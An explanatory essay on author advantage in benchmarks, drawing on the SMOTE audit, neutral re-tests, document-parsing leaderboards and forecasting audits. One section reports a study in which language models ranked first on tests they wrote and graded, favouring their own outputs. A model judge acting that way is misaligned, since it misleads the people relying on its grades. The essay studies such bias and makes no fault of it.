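# Do benchmark authors' own systems systematically win on their own benchmarks?

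## What it means to compete on your own benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each system's answers, so that systems can be ranked. In artificial intelligence (AI), the tasks may be mathematics problems, sentences to translate or bugs to fix in a program. Researchers cite the rankings as evidence that a new method works, and companies include them in product announcements.

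A benchmark author is the person or organisation that chooses the tasks and the scoring rule. Benchmark authors often include a system of their own in the ranking, alongside baselines, which are existing or simple systems that put a score in context. A score of 60% is less impressive if a keyword search gets 55%. When the author's own system comes first, the reader has to judge how far to trust the result.

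A neutral comparison is one run by people who built none of the systems compared. In *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, Boulesteix and Eugster (2018) also require that the comparison be the main point of the article, that the researchers be reasonably even-handed towards all the methods, and that they choose methods, data and criteria rationally. By their standard, someone who published a rival method six months ago may not count as neutral. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) is an example of a neutral comparison, by an author who helped develop none of the nine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun testing AI models on data they cannot have encountered before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But Boulesteix and Eugster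 complain that many journals have little interest in neutral comparisons, and for a new system the only comparison available may be the one its makers ran.

### Ten tasks and three systems

In this invented example, a small company has built Alder, a program that answers questions about office documents. The company wants to compare it with Birch, a rival product, and Cedar, a plain keyword search that serves as the baseline. An engineer at the company writes ten tasks, each worth one point. Five ask for a figure from a scanned invoice, and five ask for a clause in a long contract. She spends a day tuning each system, which means choosing its settings, prompts or surrounding software to raise its score. Birch scores 7, Alder 6 and Cedar 3.

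She has published nothing yet, and she has some doubts about her test. They are reasonable doubts.

Most customers write in about invoices, so she replaces one contract with a sixth invoice. As it happens, Birch had solved that contract and Alder had not, while both solve the new invoice. Then an update to Birch wipes out the settings she had found for it. She runs the new version as it comes, and it fails on an invoice that it used to get right. (Had an update broken Alder, she would have fixed it by the afternoon.)

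All-or-nothing scoring now seems crude to her, because a program that finds the right page but misreads the figure is more useful than one that finds nothing. She gives half a point for finding the right page. Alder had found it for all three of the questions it got wrong, Birch for one of four, and Cedar for four of seven.

Awarding half points requires reading the answers, so she writes a rubric, a list of criteria for grading open-ended answers, and gives it to a model judge, a language model that grades other systems' outputs. Under her rubric, an answer should give the figure first. Birch puts one correct figure at the end of a long paragraph, so the judge gives that answer half a point.

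Finally she writes the announcement. The customers care about invoices, so she puts the score on the six invoices in the headline. She puts the four contracts, where Alder and Birch tie at 3 points, in an appendix.

| Stage | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, out of 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| One contract swapped for an invoice | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Birch back on its default settings | 7 | 6 | 3 |
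| Half points for the right page | 8.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Model judge with a rubric | 8.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Headline: invoices only, out of 6 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Alder started one task behind and finished at 92%, against Birch's 50%. The engineer could publish a reason for each of these changes, and most readers would accept it. But she made the changes after seeing the scores, and only one of the three systems had someone involved who was looking out for it.

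Published guidelines could limit any advantage that benchmark authors have on their own benchmarks. In *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues hold that a fair comparison gives every method the same amount of time for choosing settings and handling bugs. NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators tune on one set of items and report the score on another, which they have not looked at while tuning. It suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the items for the reported score as a starting point. In a benchmark of ten tasks, that leaves only two or three for the reported score, which is one reason to distrust benchmarks that small. The network also recommends that people check a sample of any model judge's grades.

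In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) deliberately did what the engineer does by accident. They made up a prediction method called AINET, a variant of a standard technique called the elastic net, and expected it to perform no better than the original. They wrote down their plan in advance and ran the comparison on simulated data. As expected, AINET and the elastic net performed almost identically.

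Then they started to cheat, first by changing the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET began to beat ordinary logistic regression under some conditions. It still did little or no better than the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. Last, they showed only the conditions in which the data held few cases of the outcome for each variable, where AINET looked best. A worthless method now appeared to improve on established ones. For each step, Pawel and colleagues give an excuse that an author could offer a journal, such as that the remaining methods already cover a good range of flexibility or that editors want short papers. A reviewer who had not seen the original plan would have had trouble objecting.

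### Who chose the tasks, and who ran the systems

Complaints about people "marking their own homework" run together at least five situations, in which the interested party controls different things.

The oldest form is the research paper that proposes a method and compares it with rivals. The author usually assembles the data sets for that comparison, chooses the rival methods and runs all of them. Such papers mostly report wins. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) audited proposed improvements to a standard technique for data in which one category is rare, and found that the new method won 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Steady progress would produce some of these wins, and a method that beat nothing would seldom be published.

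An organisation that publishes a benchmark and enters its own system has a more lasting effect, because other people will go on using the test. It matters whether the benchmark or the system came first. Rappoport and Shamir published a comparison of existing ways to sort cancer patients into subtypes, and only afterwards added their own method, NEMO. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, consider it especially unlikely that this design favoured NEMO on purpose, and NEMO still did well when they reran it on a comparison designed by the makers of a competing method. The rerun is the better evidence, because researchers can still shape a method to a test that was fixed beforehand. A company can also stay out of its own ranking. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark for business AI systems, was written entirely by employees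 of Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. They disclose the interest and leave the company's internal results out of the paper.

Developers very often report their own scores on somebody else's benchmark. With these self-reported scores, the developer has no say over the tasks, but it still decides which version of its model to run, with what settings, and which results to announce. Those choices can be enough to skew the score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

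A developer that has funded a benchmark or seen its items also has a tie to it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can see them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the announcement of o3, a model that OpenAI promoted partly on its FrontierMath results. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known the details. In a reply quoted in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that the material would not be used in training. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but until somebody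 tested the model on the holdout, outsiders had only the verbal agreement to rely on.

In the newest case, a language model writes or grades a test that it also takes. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then had all three translate every text into English. Each model came first on the test it wrote when it also graded the translations.

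Xu and colleagues then replaced the models' grading with an independent scoring program. They measured bias as the gap between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two models' tests. The gap was between 0.09 and 0.24 places when the models only wrote the tests, and between 0.26 and 0.55 when they also did the grading. Grading therefore adds to the bias, as models tend to favour their own outputs, but some bias comes from the choice of text, apparently because each model writes in a narrow style that it also translates well. These results are for languages in which the models are weak. In widely used languages, all three models score close to perfect, which makes the effect hard to measure.

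Results differ when software can determine the answers. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to propose questions about whether one version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement. They discarded the proposers' answers and kept a question only if two independently written programs agreed on the solution. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions, and Gemini did significantly worse. This is somewhat reassuring, but each family contributed only 60 questions. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's questions, and the sample is too small to tell whether that gap was due to chance.

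These situations overlap. OpenAI's FrontierMath result for o3 was a self-reported score on a benchmark that OpenAI had paid for.

### Better, better suited, or tilted

Alder may have scored 92% because it really is the better program. This is more plausible than people usually assume, since those who understand a problem well enough to write a test for it are often the people who have worked longest on solving it.

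Another is that the company built Alder for the problem its benchmark describes. With tuned settings and whole points, Alder solves five of the six invoices and Birch solves four. On the five original contracts, Birch solves four and Alder solves two. Alder may well read invoices better than Birch, though a one-task lead is weak evidence. The broader claim that Alder is better with office documents is false, according to the engineer's own first run.

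NEMO is a real example of such a fit. It can handle patients who are missing one type of measurement, and its makers tested it on such patients, where its lead over other methods was larger than on complete data. Nießl and colleagues paired it with a rival, PINSPlus, which requires complete data, so PINSPlus's makers had no reason to test it on incomplete data.

The remaining possibility is a tilt, where something in the comparison widens the gap between the systems' scores without a matching difference in how well they do the stated job. On the invoices, Alder's lead grew from 1 point to 2.5. Birch's loss of its settings accounts for 1 point of that growth, and the judge's preference for paragraphs accounts for the remaining half point.

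Only a tilt is a measurement error. If Alder wins because it suits invoices, the score is correct, and readers need only limit their conclusion to what was tested. If Alder wins because nobody restored Birch's settings, the score is wrong even for invoices. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. An engineer who adjusts Alder until it passes these invoices may have improved it on invoices in general or only on these. Developing a method consists largely of such adjustments, and Nießl and colleagues admit that it is difficult to say when improvement becomes overfitting, meaning gains that hold only for the test at hand. The term "author advantage", meaning the part of a system's score or rank that exists because its makers also made the benchmark, therefore covers both suitability and tilt, and a single figure for it does not show how much comes from each.

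None of this requires bad faith. Boulesteix and Eugster write that when a bug makes a program perform poorly, researchers tend to hunt for the error until they find it if the program is their own, but accept the result if it is a competitor's, which leaves the competitor's score too low. Nießl and colleagues likewise attribute most such choices to honest people who resolve an ambiguity in the direction they hoped for.

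Skill in running a system has a similar effect. Alder's makers know which settings suit it, but an outsider who runs it on new documents may choose worse ones and get a lower score than it is capable of. That lower score does not by itself prove that the makers' score was too high.

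## How often authors' systems come first

Authors' systems nearly always come first in the counts that exist. Most of these counts cover research papers whose authors propose a method and test it on data they picked themselves. There is less evidence for benchmarks that other people go on to use, only a tally of ten benchmarks from the market for document-reading software.

### Papers that propose a method

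Some data sets hold very few examples of the category that matters, such as fraudulent payments among honest ones, and a program trained on them can score well by ignoring that category. SMOTE, a technique from 2002, adds artificial examples of the rare category, each at a random point between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours. Researchers have proposed improvements to it ever since, usually with a table of results in which their own version scores best.

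*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* is an audit of those tables. Four researchers at Khon Kaen University in Thailand hand-picked 76 papers, favouring highly cited ones and keeping those they judged to have had a high impact. Sessions of the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 read and coded the papers using the researchers' written rules. Other sessions then recoded a random sample without seeing the first codes. The two passes agreed on 84.2% of 1,706 values for data sets and scores, and the check led the team to fill 112 blanks and correct 13 values. Most of the errors were omissions, which should have little effect on a count of wins.

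The collection has 69 studies that propose a method, and 68 of them rank it best overall. Of those 68, 27 state no exception and 41 concede at least one. The remaining study, a preprint by Yadav and Vijay, found its new method no better than giving the rare category more weight, duplicating its examples at random, or leaving the data alone. Yadav and Vijay were the only authors to register their plan in advance. One paper cannot show that registration made the difference, but this pattern is what one would expect if the other authors had some room to choose after seeing their results.

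"Best overall" is a loose claim, so the auditors also counted individual results. In 29 papers they found scores for the new method and plain SMOTE in the same table, and they compared the two on every data set and metric. The new method won 1,102 of these comparisons, lost 293 and tied 100. Excluding ties, it won 79.0% of them, with a 95% interval from 73.3 to 84.5%. When each data set was counted once, however many metrics the paper used, the new method had 403 wins, 75 losses and 42 ties, or 84% wins excluding ties.

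Of the 29 papers, 24 report at least one comparison that SMOTE wins. Some of the new methods' wins are also narrow. On the metric that the auditors selected for each paper, one method, OREM, scores higher than SMOTE on 13 of 21 data sets, with a median lead of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another, AB-SMOTE, scores higher on only two of eight. A new method can lose about one in five of its comparisons with SMOTE, a technique from 2002, and still be presented by its authors as the best available.

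The 76 hand-picked papers are prominent ones. A systematic search by the same team found 3,097 papers that appear to propose a method of this type, and only 52 of them are among the 76. Authors in a random sample from the search were less likely than those in the hand-picked collection to repeat their experiments on different splits of the data, test for statistical significance or release their code. This gives little reason to think that evaluations in obscure papers are harder on the authors' own methods.

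Boulesteix and Eugster base their plea for neutral comparisons on a similar survey. With Sabine Lauer, they went through the titles of 5,100 articles published in seven journals between 2010 and 2012 and kept 59 on supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Of these, 55 included a comparison of at least two methods on real data. A new method was proposed in 43 of the 55, and the other 12 covered only existing methods.

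None of the 43 papers reported that the new method did worse than existing ones. The papers fell into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the authors claimed that their method was more accurate in general. In the second, they claimed similar accuracy together with some other advantage, such as speed, or better results in special cases. In the third, they said only that their method performed about as well as the others. The surveyors admit that this sorting is subjective, but by their reading only about a third of the authors claimed an outright win. By contrast, five of the 12 papers that proposed no new method named no clear winner.

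*The self‐assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011), which gave this pattern its name, examined 57 papers in computational systems biology whose authors had assessed their own methods. It reports that the authors' method was the best in "an unreasonable majority of cases", and that no paper presented a method as good but not the best. It partly blames referees and journals for requiring comparisons with other methods, which makes authors "judge, jury and executioner".

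Norel and colleagues also found that most of the papers reporting a win used only one or two metrics. When authors used more, most methods did not lead on all of them. Norel and colleagues take this as evidence that authors report results where their method is strong. That may be true, but leading on five metrics is harder than leading on one even for a method that really is better, so using more metrics would leave fewer methods leading on all of them even without selective reporting.

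### Ten benchmarks for reading documents

Public leaderboards can influence buyers for years. In *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*, Omer (2026) collected thirteen of them for software that turns scanned pages and PDF files into text, tables or answers. Ten include a system linked to the organisation behind the benchmark. All ten systems finished in the top three, and seven finished first. The rankings below are those Omer recorded on 1 September 2026.

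| Benchmark | Who is behind it | Affiliated system | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParseBench | LlamaIndex | LlamaParse Agentic | 1 |
| Nanonets IDP Leaderboard | Nanonets | Nanonets OCR-3 | 1 |
| OpenDataLoader Bench | OpenDataLoader | opendataloader (hybrid) | 1 |
| Unstructured SCORE | Unstructured | Unstructured | 1 |
| RealDocBench | Extend | Extend | 1 |
| LongExtractionBench | Reducto, as sponsor | Reducto Deep Extract | 1 |
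| MORE | Tencent researchers | HunyuanOCR | 1 |
| OmniDocBench | OpenDataLab | MinerU2.5-Pro | 2 |
| olmOCR-Bench | Ai2, a research institute | olmOCR 2 | 3 |
| MDPBench | Developers of MonkeyOCRv2 | MonkeyOCRv2-B | 3 |

Omer writes for Artifex, which sells document software in the same market and has no leaderboard of its own, so it could gain if buyers stopped trusting other companies' leaderboards. He does not mention this interest in his article, though he does write that he would expect Artifex's own engine to score near the top of any benchmark it published. The leaderboards are public, so a false rank would be easy to catch. Omer had more freedom in choosing which leaderboards to include and which result on each to treat as the headline. For example, the first place on RealDocBench is for answering questions about documents. One row also counts Reducto as an author only in a loose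 sense, since it sponsored the benchmark. Without that row, the count is six first places out of nine.

The three affiliated systems that missed first place may have ranked higher when their makers launched the benchmarks. Omer describes OmniDocBench and olmOCR-Bench as two of the most popular benchmarks in the field, so rival developers have had much more reason to improve their scores there than on a leaderboard that only one vendor quotes. The September 2026 snapshot does not show the systems' rankings at launch.

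Two of the systems did much worse on other groups' benchmarks. HunyuanOCR came first on MORE with a score of 92.42, but 18th on OmniDocBench with 89.95, and it scored 68.3 on MDPBench. Ai2's olmOCR 2 came third on its makers' benchmark but 21st of 22 on the table-extraction track of PDF Parse Bench.

These falls are less severe than they look. On OmniDocBench, the second-placed system scored 95.75, so all the systems from second place to 18th are within 5.8 points of each other, and a small difference in score can move a system down many places. The olmOCR result covers only tables. Omer warns that such comparisons mislead when people mix up different versions of a system, and he reports results on other benchmarks for only two of the ten systems. These two results show that a system that ranks first on its authors' own benchmark may not rank first elsewhere, but they don't show how large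 the drop usually is.

### What chance would give

If 20 equally good systems entered each of ten benchmarks, and one of the 20 belonged to the benchmark's author, that system would have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. Over the ten benchmarks, authors' systems would average 0.5 first places and 1.5 top-three places in total. Omer counted seven first places and ten top-three places. If the benchmarks are independent of one another, the chance of seven or more first places would be about 1 in 12 million.

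Twenty is a guess, though a reasonable one for olmOCR-Bench, which ranks more than 20 engines. Other leaderboards may be shorter, and an author who enters three versions of a product has three chances to win. Neither change rescues the idea that the authors were lucky:

| Assumption about each benchmark | First places expected in ten | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 equal entrants, one of them the author's | 0.5 | 1 in 12 million |
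| 20 equal entrants, three of them the author's | 1.5 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 5 equal entrants, one of them the author's | 2 | 1 in 1,200 |
| The author would win half of all fair comparisons | 5 | 1 in 6 |

The same reckoning works for the research papers. Studies in the SMOTE audit compare the new method with a median of seven others. If all eight were equally good, about nine of the 69 studies should have ranked their own method first, and 68 did. The older survey of classification papers is less startling. Its papers compare a median of six methods, so luck alone would put the new one on top in about seven of the 43, while about 14 or 15 of the papers claimed a general win. (That understates the gap, because some authors who claimed only a special advantage may also have had the highest score in their table.)

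However, nobody thinks that the entrants are equal, and the last row of the table shows how much depends on that assumption. An author whose system would win half of all fair comparisons could produce a record like Omer's with only a little luck and no bias in its favor.

### Progress and skill

An author's system is often the newest in the comparison, and newer systems tend to be better. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined comparisons of software for cleaning up one type of genetic data. The newer method still won 64.3% of comparisons by people who had developed neither, which the researchers attribute partly to real progress. If SMOTE's successors have improved at a similar rate, their 79.0% should be compared with a figure nearer to 64% than to 50%.

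*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports that, in the SMOTE literature, a method that leads in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it. This could happen because each method improves on the last, or because everyone ranks their own work first.

Progress is a weaker explanation for authors' wins when the rival methods are all new. *The self-assessment trap* (2011), a post on the blog Simply Statistics, describes a genomics meeting with several talks on programs that match short fragments of DNA to their place in a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and the same rival, Bowtie, second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best of them. That follows only if the speakers also tested one another's programs and ranked them below Bowtie, in which case their claims contradict each other. If each speaker compared a new program only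 with older ones, all of them could have beaten Bowtie fairly.

Authors may also win on their own benchmarks because they are good developers. That can fully explain a win on one benchmark, but it explains wins on ten benchmarks in one market less well.

Omer found seven home wins, meaning cases where an organisation won its own benchmark. If all ten organisations entered all ten benchmarks, and every benchmark fairly measured the same ability, the expected number of home wins would be no more than one, however strong each organisation was. An organisation far ahead of the rest would win all ten benchmarks, but only one of them would be its own. If the organisations were level, each would have a 1 in 10 chance of winning its own benchmark, which again makes one expected home win in total. Mixed strengths would not raise the total, because a strong organisation would take home wins away from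 the others.

Something other than skill must therefore contribute to these wins. Some leaderboards may leave out the strongest rivals. The benchmarks may also test different things, with each organisation's system doing well on the kinds of documents that organisation chose to include. This probably explains some of the wins, since the LlamaParse team criticised both OmniDocBench and olmOCR-Bench before publishing its own benchmark. Organisations would also win more often on their own benchmarks if they ran or scored systems in ways that favoured their own, or if they published only the benchmarks their systems won.

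### The losses nobody publishes

Boulesteix and Eugster illustrate this publication filter with ten research teams that have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight teams get disappointing results and drop the idea. The ninth gets a good result by luck. The tenth adjusts the method to its data until it appears to win. Only the last two write papers, so readers see two successes in two attempts.

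Filtering out failures before publication makes success look more common than it is. It also favours lucky results over typical ones, so even honestly measured published scores tend to be too high.

Omer suspects the same of benchmarks: organisations seldom publish an evaluation that undermines their product, and the ones their own system lost "quietly never ship". He has no count of these because they are unpublished, but we can estimate how many it would take to explain the tally. With 20 equal entrants, an author wins one benchmark in 20, so seven wins would take about 140 benchmarks. Three of the 133 losses are in the tally, which leaves 130 finished benchmarks that nobody released. That is hard to believe. If authors would win a third of fair comparisons, seven wins would take only 21 benchmarks, with 11 unpublished losses. That much filtering is quite plausible, but only if the authors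 are already much better than average or their benchmarks already suit them.

Dropping a research idea wastes far less work than dropping a finished benchmark. Boulesteix and Eugster remark that most researchers, themselves included, probably have more ideas that disappoint than ideas that work. If each new SMOTE method had a 1 in 8 chance of leading its comparison, 68 winners would take about 544 attempts. That number is conceivable for many research groups working over a quarter of a century. Discarding unsuccessful attempts could therefore explain much more of authors' winning record in research papers than in public benchmarks.

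An author whose system is losing can also keep working on it and publish once it leads. In *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place*, an editorial in *PLOS Computational Biology*, Peters, Brenner and colleagues (2018) expect this when researchers build a tool and its benchmark side by side, because the researchers will favour whichever approaches do well on the benchmark. They call such tools "essentially guaranteed to perform well" and advise authors to leave them out of the article or state the problem prominently.

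Authors whose system loses can also leave it out of the published results. Iterate.ai left its internal results out of its business benchmark, possibly for reasons unrelated to the score. But outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a company hiding a defeat, and a tally like Omer's would exclude that company's benchmark because it covers only leaderboards with an affiliated entry.

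## Whether the win holds when someone else runs the comparison

Counting how often authors' own methods win does not show whether those methods are better or the comparisons favoured them. A second, neutral comparison of the same two methods can help. Buchka and colleagues looked for such comparisons among methods for cleaning up data from the 450K chip, which measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in the human genome. This field suited the purpose because researchers had proposed dozens of methods for the same job and compared them many times.

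### The same pairs, judged twice

Suppose a team publishes method B with a table in which B beats an existing method, A. This is the introducing comparison, and the team wants B to win it. Later, another team publishes method C and tests it against A and B. That team wants C to win but has no stake in whether B beats A, so its table also contains a neutral comparison of A and B. A paper that proposes no method can also include a neutral comparison.

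Buchka and colleagues used only pairs of methods that appeared in both kinds of comparison. If the newer method in a pair really is better, it should tend to win in both, so progress alone cannot explain why newer methods win more often in the papers that introduce them.

The team found 27 relevant papers, which yielded 19 such pairs. Many papers test several aspects of a method separately, so the team also counted by experiment instead of by paper, which gave 28 pairs. Ties count as half a win.

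| Unit counted | Newer method wins, introducing | Newer method wins, neutral | Apparent optimism | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) | 30.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Single experiments | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) | 22.0 points | 11.2 points |

If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win about half of the neutral comparisons. They won 64.3%, and the extra 14.3 points are the apparent progress. When their own authors ran the comparison, they won 94.7%, and the further 30.4 points are the apparent optimism. Both gaps are smaller when single experiments are counted, because authors report some losses even when they rank their method first overall. In either count, optimism makes up about two thirds of the authors' margin above 50%.

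"Optimism" here includes favouritism, the authors' greater skill in running their own method, and the selective publication of methods that win.

The figures are also rough. Eighteen out of 19 comes from a small sample, and if the comparisons were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 74% to almost 100%. Buchka and colleagues gave no intervals because the same papers and methods recur, so the comparisons are not independent. They did not search the literature systematically, and they recorded who won but not by how much. The person who read the papers knew which comparisons were the authors' own, expected those to be flattering, and sometimes had to judge the winner from an unclear graph. Even so, he would have had to misjudge about six of the 19 introducing comparisons, or 23 of the 77 neutral ones, for misjudgment alone to explain the gap. The direction of the result is believable,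 but the 30.4-point gap comes from one area of genetics and can't be assumed to hold for language models.

The evidence for progress is weaker. Gardner, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, collected accuracy rankings for 498 tools from 68 neutral benchmarks across computational biology. In general, they found no correlation between a tool's age and its accuracy. If newer tools everywhere won 64% of their pairings, the rank correlation would be roughly 0.4, and the data were plentiful enough to reveal one of 0.15 between accuracy and a tool's version number. The progress in cleaning up 450K data may therefore be unusual. (Paul Gardner is an author of both papers, so this is no quarrel between rival camps.)

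Tools with more code changes and more contributors tended to be more accurate, though the correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.21). This is consistent with tools becoming accurate through years of repairs. If so, a method's newness is a poor reason to believe its authors' reported results.

### Old methods, properly run

In machine learning, few researchers have matched each comparison from a paper introducing a method with a neutral comparison. More often, researchers run a group of published methods under one set of rules.

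In 2019, Kovács ran his own comparison of SMOTE with its successors, whose authors report beating plain SMOTE in 79% of decided comparisons. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, he tested 85 methods on 104 data sets, using four kinds of learning program and four scores. One score was AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random case from the rare category above a random case from the common one.

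In the *Ranking* in the smote-variants documentation, the top four methods overall have mean AUCs of 0.9025, 0.9044, 0.9026 and 0.9023, a range of only 0.0021. Polynom-fit-SMOTE ranks first overall but sixth on AUC. ProWSyn ranks second overall, first on AUC and tenth on another of the four scores. An author could have used these figures to present either method as the best available.

According to the SMOTE audit, other independent studies find that gains across the whole SMOTE family shrink when researchers use a strong classifier and tune the threshold at which it assigns a case to the rare category. The auditors found no evidence that the new variants beat the simpler remedies of tuning that threshold and giving the rare category more weight in training.

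The best-known re-tests concern recommenders, programs that suggest films, articles or products. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, took 18 papers from leading conferences, each proposing a neural network recommender. They obtained working code and usable data for only seven. They kept the original data, settings and evaluation procedure for those papers as far as they could. They also added much simpler methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, and tried 35 settings for each of these.

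Six of the seven networks often lost to the simple methods. The table gives one result for each network. Hit rate is how often a list of suggestions includes the one item the testers hid. Recall is the share of several hidden items that the list includes, and precision is the share of the list that is correct.

| Neural network | Data and measure | Its score | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
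| CMN | CiteULike-a, hit rate in top 5 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100k, precision in top 10 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.077 | 0.184 |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 0.054 | 0.214 |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M, hit rate in top 5 | 0.549 | 0.559 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in top 20 | 0.184 | 0.291 |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 0.263 | 0.255 |

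These defeats vary in size. CMN trails by 2%, while CDL finds only a quarter as many of the hidden items as the best older method. On Epinions, another of CMN's data sets, a program that recommends the most popular items to everybody won with a hit rate of 0.543, against 0.420 for CMN. NeuMF clearly beat the simplest methods on MovieLens and lost there only to SLIM, a linear model from 2011.

Mult-VAE was the only network whose win held up. It beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%, but its lead over SLIM was at most 5% and disappeared on one of the measures.

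SpectralCF's win depended on one division of the data. Its recall was 50% higher than the best simple method's on the division its authors had published. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues divided the same data at random, as the original paper describes, SpectralCF did about as well as the popularity list. They asked SpectralCF's authors about the discrepancy and received no explanation.

In a longer version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found 26 relevant papers and could rerun 12 of them. Simple methods beat eight of the 12 networks. When the team added established linear models and similar techniques to the comparison, 11 of the 12 lost, and the remaining one was clearly ahead on only one data set.

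The re-tests themselves favored the older methods. Each network had to beat the best of a dozen or so older methods, and with that many rivals, one may come out ahead on some measure by luck. The re-testers also tuned the older methods afresh but ran nearly all the networks on the settings in the original papers, which is defensible because those settings had been chosen for the same data. The finding that 11 of 12 networks lost therefore means that the claimed advance over older methods did not hold up, not that the older methods are better. Nobody knows how the 14 papers without usable code or data would have fared.

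The problem persists in newer recommenders. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) covers systems that try to infer what a user wants, and none of the papers it examines came with code for the baselines. An outsider could try to check the new system's score but not the baselines' scores, and so could not verify the claimed win.

Reported gains also came into question in metric learning, which trains a program to place pictures of the same kind of thing close together, such as two photographs of wrens. Researchers compete mainly over the loss, the formula that penalises bad placements during training. Many papers reported that their loss more than doubled the accuracy achieved with the 2006 contrastive loss.

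Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 13 loss functions, one of them also with an added technique for picking training examples. They gave each entry 50 rounds of automatic tuning, then trained the same type of network ten times with the best settings. They measured how often a picture's nearest neighbour was of the same kind. In one of their two set-ups, the contrastive loss scored 68.1% on bird photographs, level with the best of the newer methods. It scored 81.8% on cars, where the leader scored 85.5%, and 73.1% on shop products, where the leader scored 76.2%.

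Some of the progress was real, but it came to at most 5% in these comparisons, while the papers had claimed more than 100%. Much of the discrepancy came from low scores for the old method, the contrastive loss. Several of those scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that implemented it badly, and most later authors cited them instead of running the method themselves. Their comparisons could therefore be false even if they had measured their own systems perfectly.

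### Forecasting in 2026

Researchers who forecast long series of measurements, such as electricity use or traffic, test their models on a handful of standard data sets. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) object that researchers claim wins on these data sets for very small reductions in error. Their illustrative table includes three methods from 2025 with errors of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on the same task. They also cite Brigato and colleagues, who found that no model consistently beats the others across all data sets and forecasting distances. If so, many researchers can truthfully report a win on some data set or at some distance, and a reader who sees only one of their tables may think that model is better in general.

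A more detailed re-test concerns forecasting models that keep learning after deployment, adjusting as the true values arrive. Nobody can fully check a forecast of the next 24 hours until 24 hours have passed, but some test procedures let the model learn from those values immediately, which gives it data from the future.

Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, enforced the wait inside the published code of four such methods and ran them on five data sets. All four methods improved the forecasts on one data set, which contains readings taken from an electricity transformer every 15 minutes. On the other four, the largest statistically significant improvement over the same model without adjustment was 0.5%, and at least one method made the forecasts significantly worse on each.

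The audit is not neutral by Boulesteix and Eugster's standard, because the auditors also entered their own method, which beat three of the four on the transformer readings. But the 0.5% comes from comparing each published method with its own unadjusted model, which does not involve the auditors' method. The auditors also included a competitor that they would probably have left out if they had wanted to rig the contest. It was their version of a design by Lee and colleagues, and it had lower error than their own method in five of the six settings where they ran both.

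The audit does not prove that the four original papers misreported anything, since Fentazi and colleagues split the data their own way. Their results are also a reason not to treat any rerun as the truth. The choice of training recipe for the underlying model changed its error by up to a factor of 25, far more than any of the adjustment methods did. If a neutral team picks a poor recipe, a sound method could appear useless, or the model could have so much room to improve that an ineffective method appears to help.

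Some forecasting papers compete on model size instead, since small models can run on cheap hardware. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which should be straightforward to count. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) counted them in the official code of 16 models and found that published figures differed from the code by a factor of up to 289. At least one error favored a competitor. The SparseTSF paper listed a rival model, FITS, as having 840 parameters when its code has 1,680, apparently by counting each complex number as one parameter instead of two.

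Ait Yahia and colleagues also describe a bug in forecasting code that drops the last batch of test data. Two teams can therefore report scores on the same benchmark after testing on slightly different data, and neither would notice from the other's paper.

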